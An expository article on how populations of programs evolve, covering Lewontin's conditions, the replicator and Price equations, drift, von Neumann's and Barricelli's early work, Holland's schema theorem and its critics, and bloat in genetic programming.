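# Evolutionary dynamics of self-replicating and self-modifying programs

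## What does a population of programs need in order to evolve?

Evolution by natural selection does not require living things. A computer program is a string of symbols that a machine can copy. A copy can contain an error, and the altered program may leave more or fewer copies than the original. When this happens repeatedly in a population of programs, the population evolves. Researchers have built such populations since the 1950s, some to learn how life works and some to obtain useful programs without writing them. More recent work extends the idea to AI agents that edit their own code.

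Much of the vocabulary comes from genetics. A replicator is anything that is copied and passes its features to its copies, here a program or part of one. Its genotype is the code its copies inherit, and its phenotype is the behaviour that code produces when it runs. A program's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves. When an experimenter chooses which programs to copy, "fitness" can also mean the score used to choose them.

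### The conditions

The most cited list of conditions comes from *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970). It requires that individuals in a population differ, that the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and that parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations. The list doesn't specify a mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin applied it to molecules, cells and whole populations. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) compared several versions and found the same core of variation, heredity and fitness differences. Some versions add reproduction as a separate condition, which makes sense for programs because most of them never reproduce.

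Suppose a computer memory has room for 100 programs of ten instructions each, and every generation 100 new copies replace the old programs. Without copying, the mix of programs could still change, because deleting the ones that crash would leave the rest with a larger share. But deletion only changes the shares of programs that already exist. Godfrey-Smith treats this kind of culling as only part of natural selection.

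A population of programs needs inheritance to evolve. If the copying routine shuffled each copy's instructions into random order, a good program could leave many copies, but almost none of them would work well, because they would not inherit what made their parent good. Inheritance can be inexact. Godfrey-Smith requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. A program assembled from pieces of two parents can meet that standard.

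Variation is the next requirement. If all 100 programs are identical, some will leave more copies than others and the population will stay exactly as it was. Copying errors supply the differences, for instance by swapping one instruction for another. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), which restates Lewontin's conditions, adds an upper limit: with too much variation, changes cannot accumulate. (Above a mutation rate known as the error threshold, selection can no longer preserve a given sequence.)

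The differences also have to affect copying. If two programs differ only in an instruction that never runs, only chance can make one more common than the other. Where programs copy at different speeds, fitness has to be measured as a rate, because counting copies per program can miss the effect. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both reproduce by splitting in two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but A multiplies by 2 each day and B by about 1.41, so after ten days a single A has 1,024 descendants and a single B has 32.

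A population can evolve by natural selection without scarce resources. Lewontin's example is two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. Selection still occurs if one strain divides faster than the other. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random either. Selection can act on changes that are biased towards improvement, such as those a programmer or another program might propose, but it then explains less of the result.

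### Scores, copying and self-modification

In imposed selection, an experimenter tests every program, ranks the results and copies the winners. In implicit selection there is no score, and programs that get copied more become more common. Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance in the line between natural and artificial selection, and the equations below apply to both. In practice, though, imposed selection favours whatever raises the score, whether or not the score captures what the experimenter had in mind. Implicit selection favours whatever raises the rate of copying, which can include exploiting another program.

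In many systems, an outside routine copies the programs, which play no part in the process. A self-replicating program, like those in the 1990s systems Tierra and Avida, copies itself by running its own code, so a mutation can destroy its ability to reproduce.

A test-tube experiment that Lewontin describes shows that selection can be implicit even when the molecules being selected don't copy themselves. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. Selection was implicit because nobody scored the molecules. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants. When the mixture contained a substance that inhibits RNA synthesis, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both took 1.0 minute. A program's fitness likewise depends on its environment.

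A self-modifying system changes its own code, prompts or learning rules, either while it runs or between versions. This alone does not make it evolve in the sense used here. If a single program overwrites itself, only one version exists at a time, so there is no population in which versions could differ in how often they are copied. If old and new versions coexist, and some give rise to more successors than others, Lewontin's conditions can apply, with self-modification acting as mutation.

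### The replicator equation

How quickly does a better program spread? Let x be the share of the population that one type of program makes up, w its fitness and w̄ the average fitness of all the programs. If copies are exact, the share in the next generation is

x′ = x · w / w̄

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) uses this relation to define fitness. The relation is the replicator equation for separate generations. When copying is continuous, it becomes dx/dt = x(f − f̄), where x is the type's share of the population, f is its growth rate, and f̄ is the population's average growth rate. A type's share grows while the type is fitter than average, but as it spreads it raises the average, so its advantage shrinks.

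Suppose one program among 99 others leaves 1.1 copies for every copy that each of the others leaves. The average fitness cancels out when the two types are compared, so the ratio between them, which starts at 1 to 99, grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. The new type reaches half the population when

1.1ᵗ = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.2 generations.

The faster program spreads slowly at first. It makes up 2.6 per cent of the population after 10 generations and 9 per cent after 24. It then reaches half the population by generation 48 and 99 per cent by around generation 96.

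### The Price equation

Real copying introduces errors, and errors may lean in one direction. George Price, a former chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that allows for this. It follows the population average of any measurable character z, such as a program's length or speed. In the form given by Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it reads

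Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here w is relative fitness, meaning a program's number of copies divided by the population average, and Δz is the difference between a parent's character and the average character of its copies. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when programs with more of the character leave more copies. The other term, the transmission term, is the average change between parent and copy, weighted by the parent's fitness.

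The derivation starts from the new average, E(w(z + Δz)), which weights each parent in proportion to the copies it leaves. Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Since relative fitness averages one, E(wz) − E(z) equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is by definition the covariance of w and z.

In a hypothetical population of four programs, two have 10 instructions and two have 20, so the average length is 15. The short ones leave three copies between them and the long ones leave one. Selection alone would lower the average to 12.5, a change of −2.5. If copying errors also insert one extra instruction into every copy, the transmission term is +1 and the new average is 13.5.

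If the errors inserted 2.5 instructions per copy on average, the two terms would cancel, and the average length would stay at 15 for that generation even though short programs left three times as many copies as long ones. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which wealth is heritable and wealthier individuals have more offspring, but offspring tend to be poorer than their parents. In a numerical version with twelve individuals, the population does not change. Meeting Lewontin's conditions therefore does not guarantee that a population will change, and an experimenter who sees no change in a population of programs cannot conclude that selection is absent.

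Critics complain that the equation is empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer's advice that a team wins by scoring one more goal than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing, but defends it as a general definition of selection. Frank grants that the equation in its abstract form lacks the information needed to follow a population through many generations, and that a forecast needs further assumptions about fitness and inheritance. This limit seems tolerable for work on programs, because a computer can log every copying event, which lets an experimenter measure both terms directly.

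### Drift

When the example of the 99 programs and their faster rival runs on a real computer with the population fixed at 100, the faster program usually dies out. The replicator equation treats shares of the population as continuous quantities, but a program cannot leave 1.1 copies. It leaves a whole number, which depends largely on chance. Drift is change caused by chance in which programs are copied, rather than by differences in fitness. Gardner keeps drift out of the selection term by defining fitness as an expectation over the possible outcomes, so extra copies due to luck do not count as selection.

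Population geneticists measure the effect by the chance of fixation, the probability that the descendants of one new variant eventually take over the whole population. A neutral variant, one that makes no difference to fitness, has a 1/N chance of fixation in a population of N programs. This is because the whole population will eventually descend from just one of the N programs alive now, and if no program has an advantage, each is equally likely to be that ancestor.

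For a variant with advantage s, the usual estimate comes from the Wright–Fisher model, in which chance draws the parents of each new generation, with fitter programs more likely to be drawn. Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, give it as

P = (1 − e⁻²ˢ) / (1 − e⁻²ᴺˢ)

With s = 0.1 and N = 100, this comes to about 18 per cent. A neutral variant would have a 1 per cent chance, so the advantage helps a great deal, but the improvement is still lost more than four times out of five. Much of the loss happens in the first generation. According to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, the chance that a new variant in a large population leaves no copies in that generation is about e⁻⁽¹⁺ˢ⁾, which is a third when s is 0.1. The improvement can still spread through the population if it keeps arising,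 which at 18 per cent each time takes between five and six appearances on average.

The 18 per cent depends on the model. In the Moran model, one program at a time reproduces and another, picked at random, dies. With the same numbers, Servajean and Bitbol's formula for this model gives only about 9 per cent, because programs vary more in how many copies they leave. Haldane's formula, a rule of thumb set out in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, gives the chance of fixation in a large population as roughly 2s divided by the variance in offspring number. An experimenter who makes the number of copies per program less random should therefore lose fewer improvements.

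Harmful changes are also more likely to take over small populations. By the Wright–Fisher formula, a variant that copies 1 per cent more slowly than the others has a 0.3 per cent chance of taking over a population of 100, about a third of the chance it would have if it copied at the same rate. In a population of 10,000 the chance is practically zero. Harmful changes are not always a drawback, because they can move a population off a minor peak in a rugged fitness landscape, where any single mutation lowers fitness. Servajean and Bitbol simulated populations on such landscapes. Averaged over many landscapes of several kinds, the first peak a population reached was often highest at an intermediate population size, although larger populations did better in the very long run.

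### Von Neumann's automaton

The equations assume copying without explaining it. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could reproduce, and how its descendants could become more complicated than it was. Organisms evidently do both. Yet, as von Neumann pointed out in lectures given in 1949, a machine able to build another must contain a full description of the other, plus rules for building it, and so ought to be the more complicated of the two. He concluded that there is a minimum level of complexity, below which machines can make only simpler machines and above which they can make equally or more complicated ones. He guessed that the minimum would be millions of parts.

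*The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951) describes a machine that reproduces itself. Machine A builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and machine B copies instructions without acting on them. A controller C first has A build the described machine, then has B copy the instructions, and finally inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it. A, B and C together form a machine D. When D is given instructions that describe D, it builds another D, gives it a copy of the instructions, and so reproduces. This avoids an infinite regress because the instructions need to describe only D, not themselves.

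The machine therefore uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. Without the copying, the offspring would have no description and could not reproduce. If the machine only copied the description, changes in it would never affect any machine's behaviour. A copying error does not change the first offspring's body, which A has already built, but that offspring builds its own offspring from the altered description and passes the alteration on to them. Damage to a machine's body does not change the description, so the next generation does not inherit the damage.

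Von Neumann noted that most errors in the description of D are fatal because they damage the machinery of reproduction. But the instructions can also describe an extra device F that the machine builds besides its offspring. An error in the description of F turns it into some F′ while the machine goes on reproducing, so selection can act on the change.

Von Neumann worked out one version in detail for a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change state according to their own states and those of their neighbours. One machine with its description needed about 200,000 cells, as Taylor and Dorin (2020) recount in *From Idea to Reality*, and nobody ran even a simplified version until 1995. Von Neumann's machine could also carry out any computation, but Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that this ability does not guarantee self-replication.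 They constructed a cellular automaton that can run any computation but cannot sustain non-trivial self-replication, because its computing units halt whenever they come near one another or enter each other's territory.

### Barricelli's numbers

The first populations to evolve inside a computer were much simpler than von Neumann's machine. Alan Turing had made some small trials, with little success according to Taylor, Dorin and Korb in *Digital Genesis*. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a visitor to von Neumann's group at Princeton, used the group's new computer at night, when it was free of defence work. His world was a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number, with rules that had the numbers' reproduction built in.

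In the simplest version, which Barricelli first tried by hand on graph paper, a number n copied itself n cells to the right, or to the left if n was negative. When two copies fell on the same cell, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. The numbers reproduced, passed on their values and mutated, but the population settled into a stable state and the numbers never became, in Barricelli's words, "anything more complex than plain numbers".

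Barricelli then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number at a particular place nearby. Groups of numbers emerged that reproduced together. Over thousands of generations, one dominant kind of group replaced another, and when Barricelli set evolved groups against each other, the results indicated that evolution had improved their ability to survive. Parasites also appeared, as did groups that repaired damage to themselves. In experiments in 1959 and 1960, groups competing for a cell played a simple board game for it, and part of each group's number sequence determined its strategy. Play improved in several runs, though not consistently, and in at least one a parasite disrupted further improvement.

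Barricelli's original report appeared in Italian in 1954 and in English in 2026, as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*. He argued that reproduction and heritable mutation could not by themselves explain how a process like biological evolution starts. He thought at least one more principle was necessary, and proposed symbiosis. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), who replicated the experiments in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, note that worlds with a single rule throughout produced cooperating groups but no open-ended evolution, while worlds with different rules in different patches stayed active for longer.

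## Does selection build good solutions from good parts, as Holland argued?

Barricelli had concluded that evolution needs separate parts that join together. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, took a related view in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975), arguing that selection spreads good parts of solutions through a population and that recombination joins them into better wholes. The book offered an algorithm, a theorem about it, and an argument that the algorithm divides its effort nearly as well as possible. The theorem is correct, but it supports Holland's larger claim much less than many readers supposed.

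### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is a simple form of imposed selection. Each candidate solution is a string of bits, and the experimenter supplies a fitness function that scores each string. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) describe the usual cycle in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*. The algorithm starts with random strings and copies high-scoring strings more often. In Holland's version, the expected number of copies is proportional to the score. The algorithm then pairs the copies. With a probability called the crossover rate, it cuts both members of a pair at the same random point and swaps everything after the cut. Finally, it flips each bit with a small probability, the mutation rate, and the offspring replace the old generation.

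Suppose the score is the number of 1s, and the population is 11010, 10110, 01000 and 00001. The scores are 3, 3, 1 and 1, so the first two strings leave an average of 1.5 copies each and the last two leave 0.5 each. If 11010 and 10110 pair up and the cut falls after the second bit, the offspring are 11110, which scores higher than both parents, and 10010, which scores lower.

### The schema theorem

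Holland's "parts" are schemas, which are templates with a fixed bit in some positions and a star, which matches either bit, in the rest. The schema 11\*\*\* covers all eight five-bit strings that begin with two 1s. A schema's order is its number of fixed bits, which is 2 for 11\*\*\*. Its defining length is the distance between its outermost fixed bits, which is 1 for 11\*\*\* and 4 for 1\*\*\*0.

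Every five-bit string belongs to 32 schemas, because each position can either keep its bit or become a star. Scoring one string therefore gives a little information about all 32 at once. Holland called this implicit parallelism, and it is the reason to hope a modest population can search a huge space.

The schema theorem gives a lower limit on how many strings in the next generation will belong to a schema. Let m be the number that belong to it now, f their average fitness and f̄ the average of the whole population. Selection alone would give m · f / f̄ on average. Crossover can then break the schema, but only if the cut falls between its outermost fixed bits. A string of L bits has L − 1 places to cut, and d of them lie inside a schema of defining length d, so at crossover rate c the chance of a break is at most c · d / (L − 1). It is "at most" because the other parent may happen to supply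 the missing bits. With mutation rate u, all k fixed bits survive with probability (1 − u)ᵏ, which is at least 1 − ku. Together these give

m′ ≥ m · (f / f̄) · [1 − c · d / (L − 1) − k · u]

where m′ is the expected number in the next generation.

Crossover is more likely to break up a schema whose fixed bits are far apart. Suppose strings have five bits, the crossover rate is 0.7, the mutation rate is 0.01, and the schemas 11\*\*\* and 1\*\*\*0 are both 25 per cent fitter than average. For 11\*\*\*, the theorem's lower limit on growth per generation is 1.25 × (1 − 0.175 − 0.02), or about 1.01, so the schema should at least keep its numbers. For 1\*\*\*0, every possible cut falls between the two fixed bits, and the limit is 1.25 × (1 − 0.7 − 0.02) = 0.35. This schema could therefore lose almost two thirds of its members in one generation, despite having the same fitness advantage.

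While a compact, fit schema is rare, its numbers can grow by a roughly constant factor each generation, which means exponentially.

### From the theorem to the hypothesis

The building-block hypothesis is that genetic algorithms work by finding short, low-order, fit schemas and using crossover to combine them into longer, fitter ones. This goes well beyond the schema theorem, which concerns schemas already in the population. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't explain how new schemas appear and includes crossover only as a process that disrupts schemas.

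Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, gives a case in which the schema theorem holds but the search is useless. One string, the needle, has high fitness, and all the others are equally poor. Once the population contains the needle, every short schema that includes it has above-average fitness and spreads, as the theorem requires. But if the needle is 11111, seven of the eight strings in 11\*\*\* are poor, and belonging to that schema does not make a new string more likely to be good. Altenberg also cites Radcliffe's objection that the theorem holds even when solutions are encoded as strings at random, a case in which nobody expects to beat random search.

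Altenberg located the gap in Holland's argument with the Price equation, which tracks the population average of any trait. If the trait is 1 for strings in a given schema and 0 for all others, its average is the schema's share of the population, and the equation yields the schema theorem. If the trait is instead 1 for strings whose fitness exceeds some high threshold, its average is the share of very good strings, which is what a user of the algorithm cares about. Each version of the trait has its own covariance with parental fitness, and one can be positive while the other is zero. For a genetic algorithm to beat random search, fitter parents generally have to produce more offspring above the threshold. Selection cannot guarantee this, because it depends on whether crossover and mutation suit the problem.

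Altenberg then derived what he called the "missing" schema theorem. Single-point crossover cuts a string into two complementary pieces at one place, so it can divide a five-bit string in only four ways. Crossover helps if strings assembled from two fit pieces tend to be fit themselves, but it hurts if good combinations are already more common than random mixing would make them, because it breaks more of them than it creates. This comes close to a precise version of the building-block hypothesis, except that it is a condition a problem may or may not meet.

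### The bandit argument

Holland had another reason to think exponential growth desirable. He considered a gambler with a fixed number of coins and a slot machine with two arms, one of which pays better on average, though the gambler doesn't know which. Testing both arms wastes coins on the worse one, but testing too little risks settling on it. Holland's solution was to try both arms equally often for a while and then put every remaining coin into the one that had paid more. The best length for the trial period grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of coins, so the arm that appears better should receive exponentially more trials than the other. Holland read the schema theorem as showing that a genetic algorithm allocates trials among competing schemas in much the same way.

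Holland's plan fixes the number of trials in advance. Rudolph, in *Reflections on Bandit Problems and Selection Methods in Uncertain Environments*, showed that the gambler can do better by checking the evidence after every pair of pulls and stopping the trials once it is strong enough. When the budget is large, this can cut the expected loss to as little as a quarter of that under Holland's plan. Rudolph therefore called the claim of minimal loss "untenable". Macready and Wolpert (1998), in *Bandit problems and the exploration/exploitation tradeoff*, also corrected the claim that genetic algorithms are optimal for this problem.

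Rudolph's analysis of selection gave mixed results. A population of two that simply keeps the winner of each comparison does very badly, because it keeps no record of earlier results. A larger population spread out in space, where only neighbours compete, can store that record and behave like the better test if its size is set correctly. But even if selection were a perfect bandit strategy, that would not show that it builds good solutions, because such a strategy maximises the total payoff over the whole run, while a person using a genetic algorithm usually wants one excellent string at the end.

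### Counting what crossover creates

Later theorists replied to these criticisms by replacing Holland's inequality with exact equations. Stephens and Waelbroeck (1997), in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, added the term that the inequality leaves out, the schemas that crossover rebuilds from parts in different parents. For a schema with two fixed bits, and ignoring mutation, its expected share of the next generation is

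s − [c · d / (L − 1)] · (s − a · b)

where s is its share after selection, and a and b are the shares of strings that carry its left and right bits. The product ab is how common the combination would be if the two bits were mixed at random. When it exceeds s, crossover creates more copies of the schema than it destroys.

This can reverse the earlier ranking. Suppose there is no mutation, 1\*\*\*0 makes up 20 per cent of the population before selection and 25 per cent after it, and 60 per cent of the selected strings begin with 1 and 60 per cent end with 0. Holland's inequality gives a lower bound of 7.5 per cent for the schema's share of the next generation, but the exact share is 32.7 per cent. A compact schema such as 11\*\*\* with the same shares would reach only 26.9 per cent, because fewer cuts fall inside it and crossover therefore assembles it less often. Stephens and Waelbroeck conclude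 that genetic algorithms do not generally favour short schemas, and that they tend to favour long ones where rebuilding outweighs destruction.

In their account, a schema's success depends on its effective fitness, which includes the effects of crossover and mutation as well as its score. Effective fitness can differ greatly from the score. In one of their examples, the strings 11 and 00 have fitness 1, and 10 and 01 have fitness 0. If crossover always occurs, half of the population at equilibrium has zero fitness, because crossing 11 with 00 keeps producing 10 and 01.

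The exact equations support part of Holland's argument. In them, larger schemas form from smaller ones, and those from still smaller ones, down to single bits, which crossover cannot cut. But whether fit parts make a fit whole still depends on the problem. The equations also give only expected numbers, and in a real population of a hundred or so strings, chance can remove a part before crossover has used it.

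### The Royal Road

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland tested the hypothesis on problems designed to suit it. Their original Royal Road function scores strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earns 8 points if all its bits are 1 and nothing otherwise. Completing two neighbouring blocks that form a pair earns a further 16 points, completing either half of the string earns 32, and completing the whole string earns 64. The name came from the expectation that these intermediate rewards would lead a genetic algorithm directly to the highest-scoring string.

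With a population of 128, the algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the string of all 1s with crossover and 1,022 without it. A hill climber, a program that repeatedly changes one string and keeps the improvements, never found it in 50 runs. These results supported Holland. Mitchell and colleagues then removed the rewards for pairs and halves, expecting to make the problem harder, but the average fell to 427 generations.

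Comparisons with other hill climbers weakened Holland's argument more. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest used a simpler function, R1, which gives 8 points for each complete block and no other points. Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations, each scoring one string, to find the optimum. Two hill climbers failed to find it within 256,000 evaluations. A third, random-mutation hill climbing, which flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls, needed only 6,179.

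Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the hill climbers differ in how they treat ties. A block with seven 1s scores no more than a block with none, so most single flips leave the score unchanged. The two unsuccessful methods accept only improvements, and they restart from a new random string when no flip improves the score. Random-mutation hill climbing also accepts ties, so it can keep changing the string without raising the score until it completes a block by chance. It then keeps that block, because any flip inside it would lower the score.

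The time this wandering should take can be calculated. Finding one eight-bit block takes 301.2 evaluations on average. Later blocks take longer because flips that fall in finished blocks are useless, and when half the blocks are done, so are half the flips. The expected total is 301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 6,549 evaluations, close to the measured 6,179.

The genetic algorithm was slow at least partly because of hitchhiking. When a string completes a valuable block, selection copies the whole string, including any 0s elsewhere in it. Those 0s spread with the block, and strings that had made progress in other places disappear. In the original function, a string with one complete pair of blocks scored 32 points and a string with a single block scored only 8. Descendants of the better string could take over within a few generations, and the population then had to rediscover the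 blocks it had lost. This explains why removing the intermediate rewards helped. Hitchhiking also undermines implicit parallelism, because strings that share a recent ancestor are not independent samples of the schemas they carry.

To find out how fast a genetic algorithm could be, Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealised version that is given the desired blocks in advance. It draws random strings, saves any new block it finds, and instantly crosses it into the saved string. On R1 this would take about 700 evaluations. No real algorithm has that information, but the calculation shows what one would have to approximate. To do so, it would have to meet conflicting requirements. Selection must be strong enough to keep good blocks but weak enough that their carriers do not take over, and mutation must maintain variety without destroying what selection has found.

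Mitchell and colleagues got closer to the balance with R4, a function on 128 bits that gives only a small, equal bonus for each new level of combined blocks. On R4, the genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels about twice as often as random-mutation hill climbing, and much faster. Neither method reached the fourth level within a million evaluations.

Hitchhiking is one of several explanations that researchers have proposed for the failure on R1, according to *The Royal Road Not Taken* (Howard and Sheppard, 2004). The failure also extended beyond invented functions. Juels and Wattenberg found that simple random hill climbing matched or beat published genetic algorithms on a standard logic problem and on scheduling jobs in a workshop.

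### Where crossover does help

In *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing*, Prügel-Bennett (2004) devised a problem in which fitness rises steadily except for a series of hurdles. A genetic algorithm with crossover substantially outperformed both hill climbers and a genetic algorithm without crossover.

Sudholt (2014), in *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, proved that crossover speeds up search on the simplest building-block problem, OneMax, where a string's score is the number of 1s it contains. On strings of n bits, the best algorithm that uses only standard mutation needs about e · n · ln n evaluations, while a broad class of genetic algorithms with crossover needs at most about half as many. For 1,000 bits, the leading terms are roughly 18,800 and 9,400.

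Crossover's advantage comes from mutations that improve one part of a string and spoil another. Suppose 11100 mutates into 11010. Both score 3, but a hill climber that holds one string can keep only one of them. A population can keep both, and crossover can combine the third bit of the first with the fourth bit of the second to make 11110. Sudholt found a similar advantage in experiments on Royal Road functions with 200 blocks of five bits.

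This is Holland's mechanism at work, but in algorithms that differ from his. Sudholt's algorithms always keep the best strings found so far and, when scores tie, discard duplicates first. Other researchers have proved that the classic algorithm with fitness-proportional selection needs exponential time even on OneMax, with or without crossover, if the population is small relative to the string length. Most strings on OneMax have similar scores, so a string with 510 ones out of 1,000 gets only 2 per cent more copies than a string with 500, and selection barely favours the better string.

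Keeping variety is harder when parts have different values. Sudholt showed that a two-member algorithm that always breeds from its fittest string gains nothing from crossover when every bit carries a different random weight. Two different strings then almost never tie, so the algorithm breeds only from the fitter one, and any good parts in the weaker one go unused. An algorithm with a population of five and random parent selection did benefit from crossover.

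Theorists also study Jump functions, where a search must change k bits at once to cross a gap. With mutation alone, this takes on the order of nᵏ evaluations for strings of n bits. According to *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026), proofs for standard algorithms with realistic crossover rates show a speedup of roughly a factor of n. Many of those proofs assume that mutation supplies all the useful variety and that crossover produces the worst possible offspring, so the true benefit may be larger.

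Selection can therefore build good solutions from good parts, but only under two conditions that Holland's theorem does not guarantee: combining fit parts must produce a fit whole, and the population must keep different parts long enough for crossover to join them.

### Classifier systems

Holland also wanted to explain how a single agent could adapt. His model was the classifier system, a program whose behaviour comes from a population of if–then rules called classifiers. Each rule has a condition, written like a schema with fixed bits and wild cards, and a message to send when the condition is met. Sensors post bit strings describing the agent's surroundings to a shared list. Rules whose conditions match a string on the list compete to post their own messages, which can trigger other rules or make the agent act.

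Rules compete in an auction. Each rule has a strength, and a matching rule bids a fixed fraction of it. Each winner gives its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. When the agent earns a reward, the rules active at that moment share it. Holland called this the bucket brigade because strength passes back along a chain of rules like buckets along a line of firefighters.

Suppose a rule bids a tenth of its strength S and receives an income R each time it fires. Each firing changes its strength to S − 0.1S + R, so its strength settles at 10R. If the last rule in a chain earns a reward of 50, its strength approaches 500 and its bid approaches 50. The rule before it receives that bid as income, so that rule's strength also approaches 500. After enough repetitions, even an early rule that never directly earns a reward gets credit for making the reward possible.

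A genetic algorithm supplies new rules by periodically copying strong ones, applying crossover and mutation, and replacing weak ones, so strength serves as fitness. But rules that depend on each other to earn a reward also compete to be copied. An ordinary genetic algorithm tends to fill a population with near-copies of one successful individual, but an agent needs different rules that work together. Mitchell and colleagues list classifier systems among the cases where this tendency causes problems.

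Rules that are too general cause another problem. For example, a general rule might earn 100 in one situation and nothing in another that is equally common, while a specialist always earns 40 in the second. The general rule averages 50, so it can outbid the specialist in the second situation, where it earns nothing. In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, a classifier system that gives the specialist higher fitness because it bases a rule's fitness on how accurately the rule predicts its reward instead of how large the reward is.

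### Echo

Holland presented Echo in the 1992 edition of the book and developed it in *Hidden Order* (1995). Its agents live at sites on a grid, where they collect resources represented by letters. An agent's genotype consists of the same letters, and the agent can reproduce only when it has gathered enough of them to build a copy. An agent with the genotype aabc, for example, needs two of a, one of b and one of c. Agents that gather what they need sooner leave more copies, so selection happens implicitly, without anyone scoring the agents. Agents also give up resources over time, and those that die return what they hold to their site.

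Agents meet at random and can fight, trade or mate. Each agent has tags, which are short strings that other agents can detect, and inherited conditions that determine how it responds to other agents' tags. For example, an agent whose combat condition is ab will attack one whose tag starts with ab. The winner of a fight takes the loser's resources, including those in the loser's genotype. Trade and mating happen only if each agent's condition matches the other's tag. When two agents mate, they exchange parts of their genotypes by crossover.

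Holland illustrated the model with three species. Flies attack caterpillars, ants attack flies, and caterpillars give nectar to ants. A caterpillar that gives away nectar has less left for reproduction, but it may survive longer because ants keep the flies away. The trait's value depends on how many ants and flies are nearby, so no fixed score could represent it.

The tags and conditions of Echo's agents can evolve, but Holland wrote the rules for fighting, trading and mating into the model. An outside routine copies an agent once it has collected the materials, so the agents are not self-replicating programs. For the same reason, a mutation can change what an agent must gather but cannot damage the copying process.

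## Why do evolved programs grow, and why do they become hard to change?

Holland's bit strings keep the same length throughout a run, but genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza set out in a 1992 book, evolves programs that can be any size. Without a size limit, the programs usually grow far beyond what their task needs, and random variation then has almost no effect on the largest ones.

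### Programs as trees

Koza represented each program as a tree. The leaves are inputs or constants, and every other node is a function that acts on the results from the nodes below it. The top node, called the root, gives the program's output. For example, the expression x + (x + 1) is a tree of five nodes: two additions and three leaves.

A run starts with small random trees. The experimenter supplies test cases, each an input with its correct output, and scores each program by its total error. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws a few programs at random, often seven, and makes the best one a parent. Subtree crossover then picks a random node in each of two parents and replaces the subtree at the first parent's node with a copy of the subtree at the second's. Because any subtree can end up anywhere, every function has to accept whatever another function returns, and division by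 zero has to return an agreed value instead of crashing the program.

Suppose the target is x² + x and the test inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the correct outputs are 0, 2, 6 and 12. One parent is x + (x + 1), with a total error of 8, and the other is (x × x) − 3, with a total error of 18. If crossover replaces x + 1 in the first parent with x × x from the second, the child is x + (x × x), which matches the target. Each parent has five nodes, so if every node is equally likely to be chosen, the chance of this pair of cuts is 1 in 25. Crossover could also replace the leaf 1 with the whole of the second parent. That child, x + (x + ((x × x) − 3)), has a total error of 6, which is lower than either parent's, but it has nine nodes instead of five.

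### Bloat

Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in performance. Researchers noticed it in the early 1990s, when average program size in their runs would start to climb quickly while scores hardly changed. Bloated programs are slow to run and hard to read, and they may do badly on inputs outside the test cases.

Crossover alone does not raise the average size. It picks the piece to remove and the piece to insert in the same way, so on average the two are equally large. The expected mean size in the next generation is therefore

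μ′ = Σ ℓ · p(ℓ)

where ℓ is a program size and p(ℓ) is the probability that selection picks a parent of that size. Take three programs of size 10, 20 and 30 with fitness 1, 1 and 2. If selection is proportional to fitness, the probabilities are ¼, ¼ and ½, and the new mean is 2.5 + 5 + 15 = 22.5, up from 20. In the Price equation, this whole change belongs to the selection term.

If all the programs had been equally fit, the expected mean length would have stayed at 20. Under this kind of crossover, programs grow steadily only if longer ones become parents more often than their numbers would predict. Explanations of bloat differ on why this happens.

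### Why longer programs leave more copies

The oldest explanation is that extra code protects working code from random cuts. Much of a large tree consists of introns, a term borrowed from genetics for code that cannot affect the output. Suppose two programs with the same score each have 10 working nodes, but one tree has 20 nodes in total and the other has 100. A random cut hits working code half the time in the small tree and a tenth of the time in the large one. If every hit ruins the child, 50 per cent of the small program's children work and 90 per cent of the large program's do, so the large program has higher effective fitness.

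Removal bias is a subtler cause of growth. Unused code tends to be near the bottom of the program tree, where subtrees are small. A child that keeps its parent's score has often lost only a small piece of unused code and gained a piece of ordinary size. The children that survive selection are therefore longer than their parents on average, even though crossover as a whole adds as much code as it removes.

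A third proposal is that programs grow because most programs with a given score are long. Beyond a certain length, the distribution of scores hardly changes as programs get longer, but the number of possible programs keeps growing exponentially. A search that wanders among equally good programs will therefore tend to find long ones.

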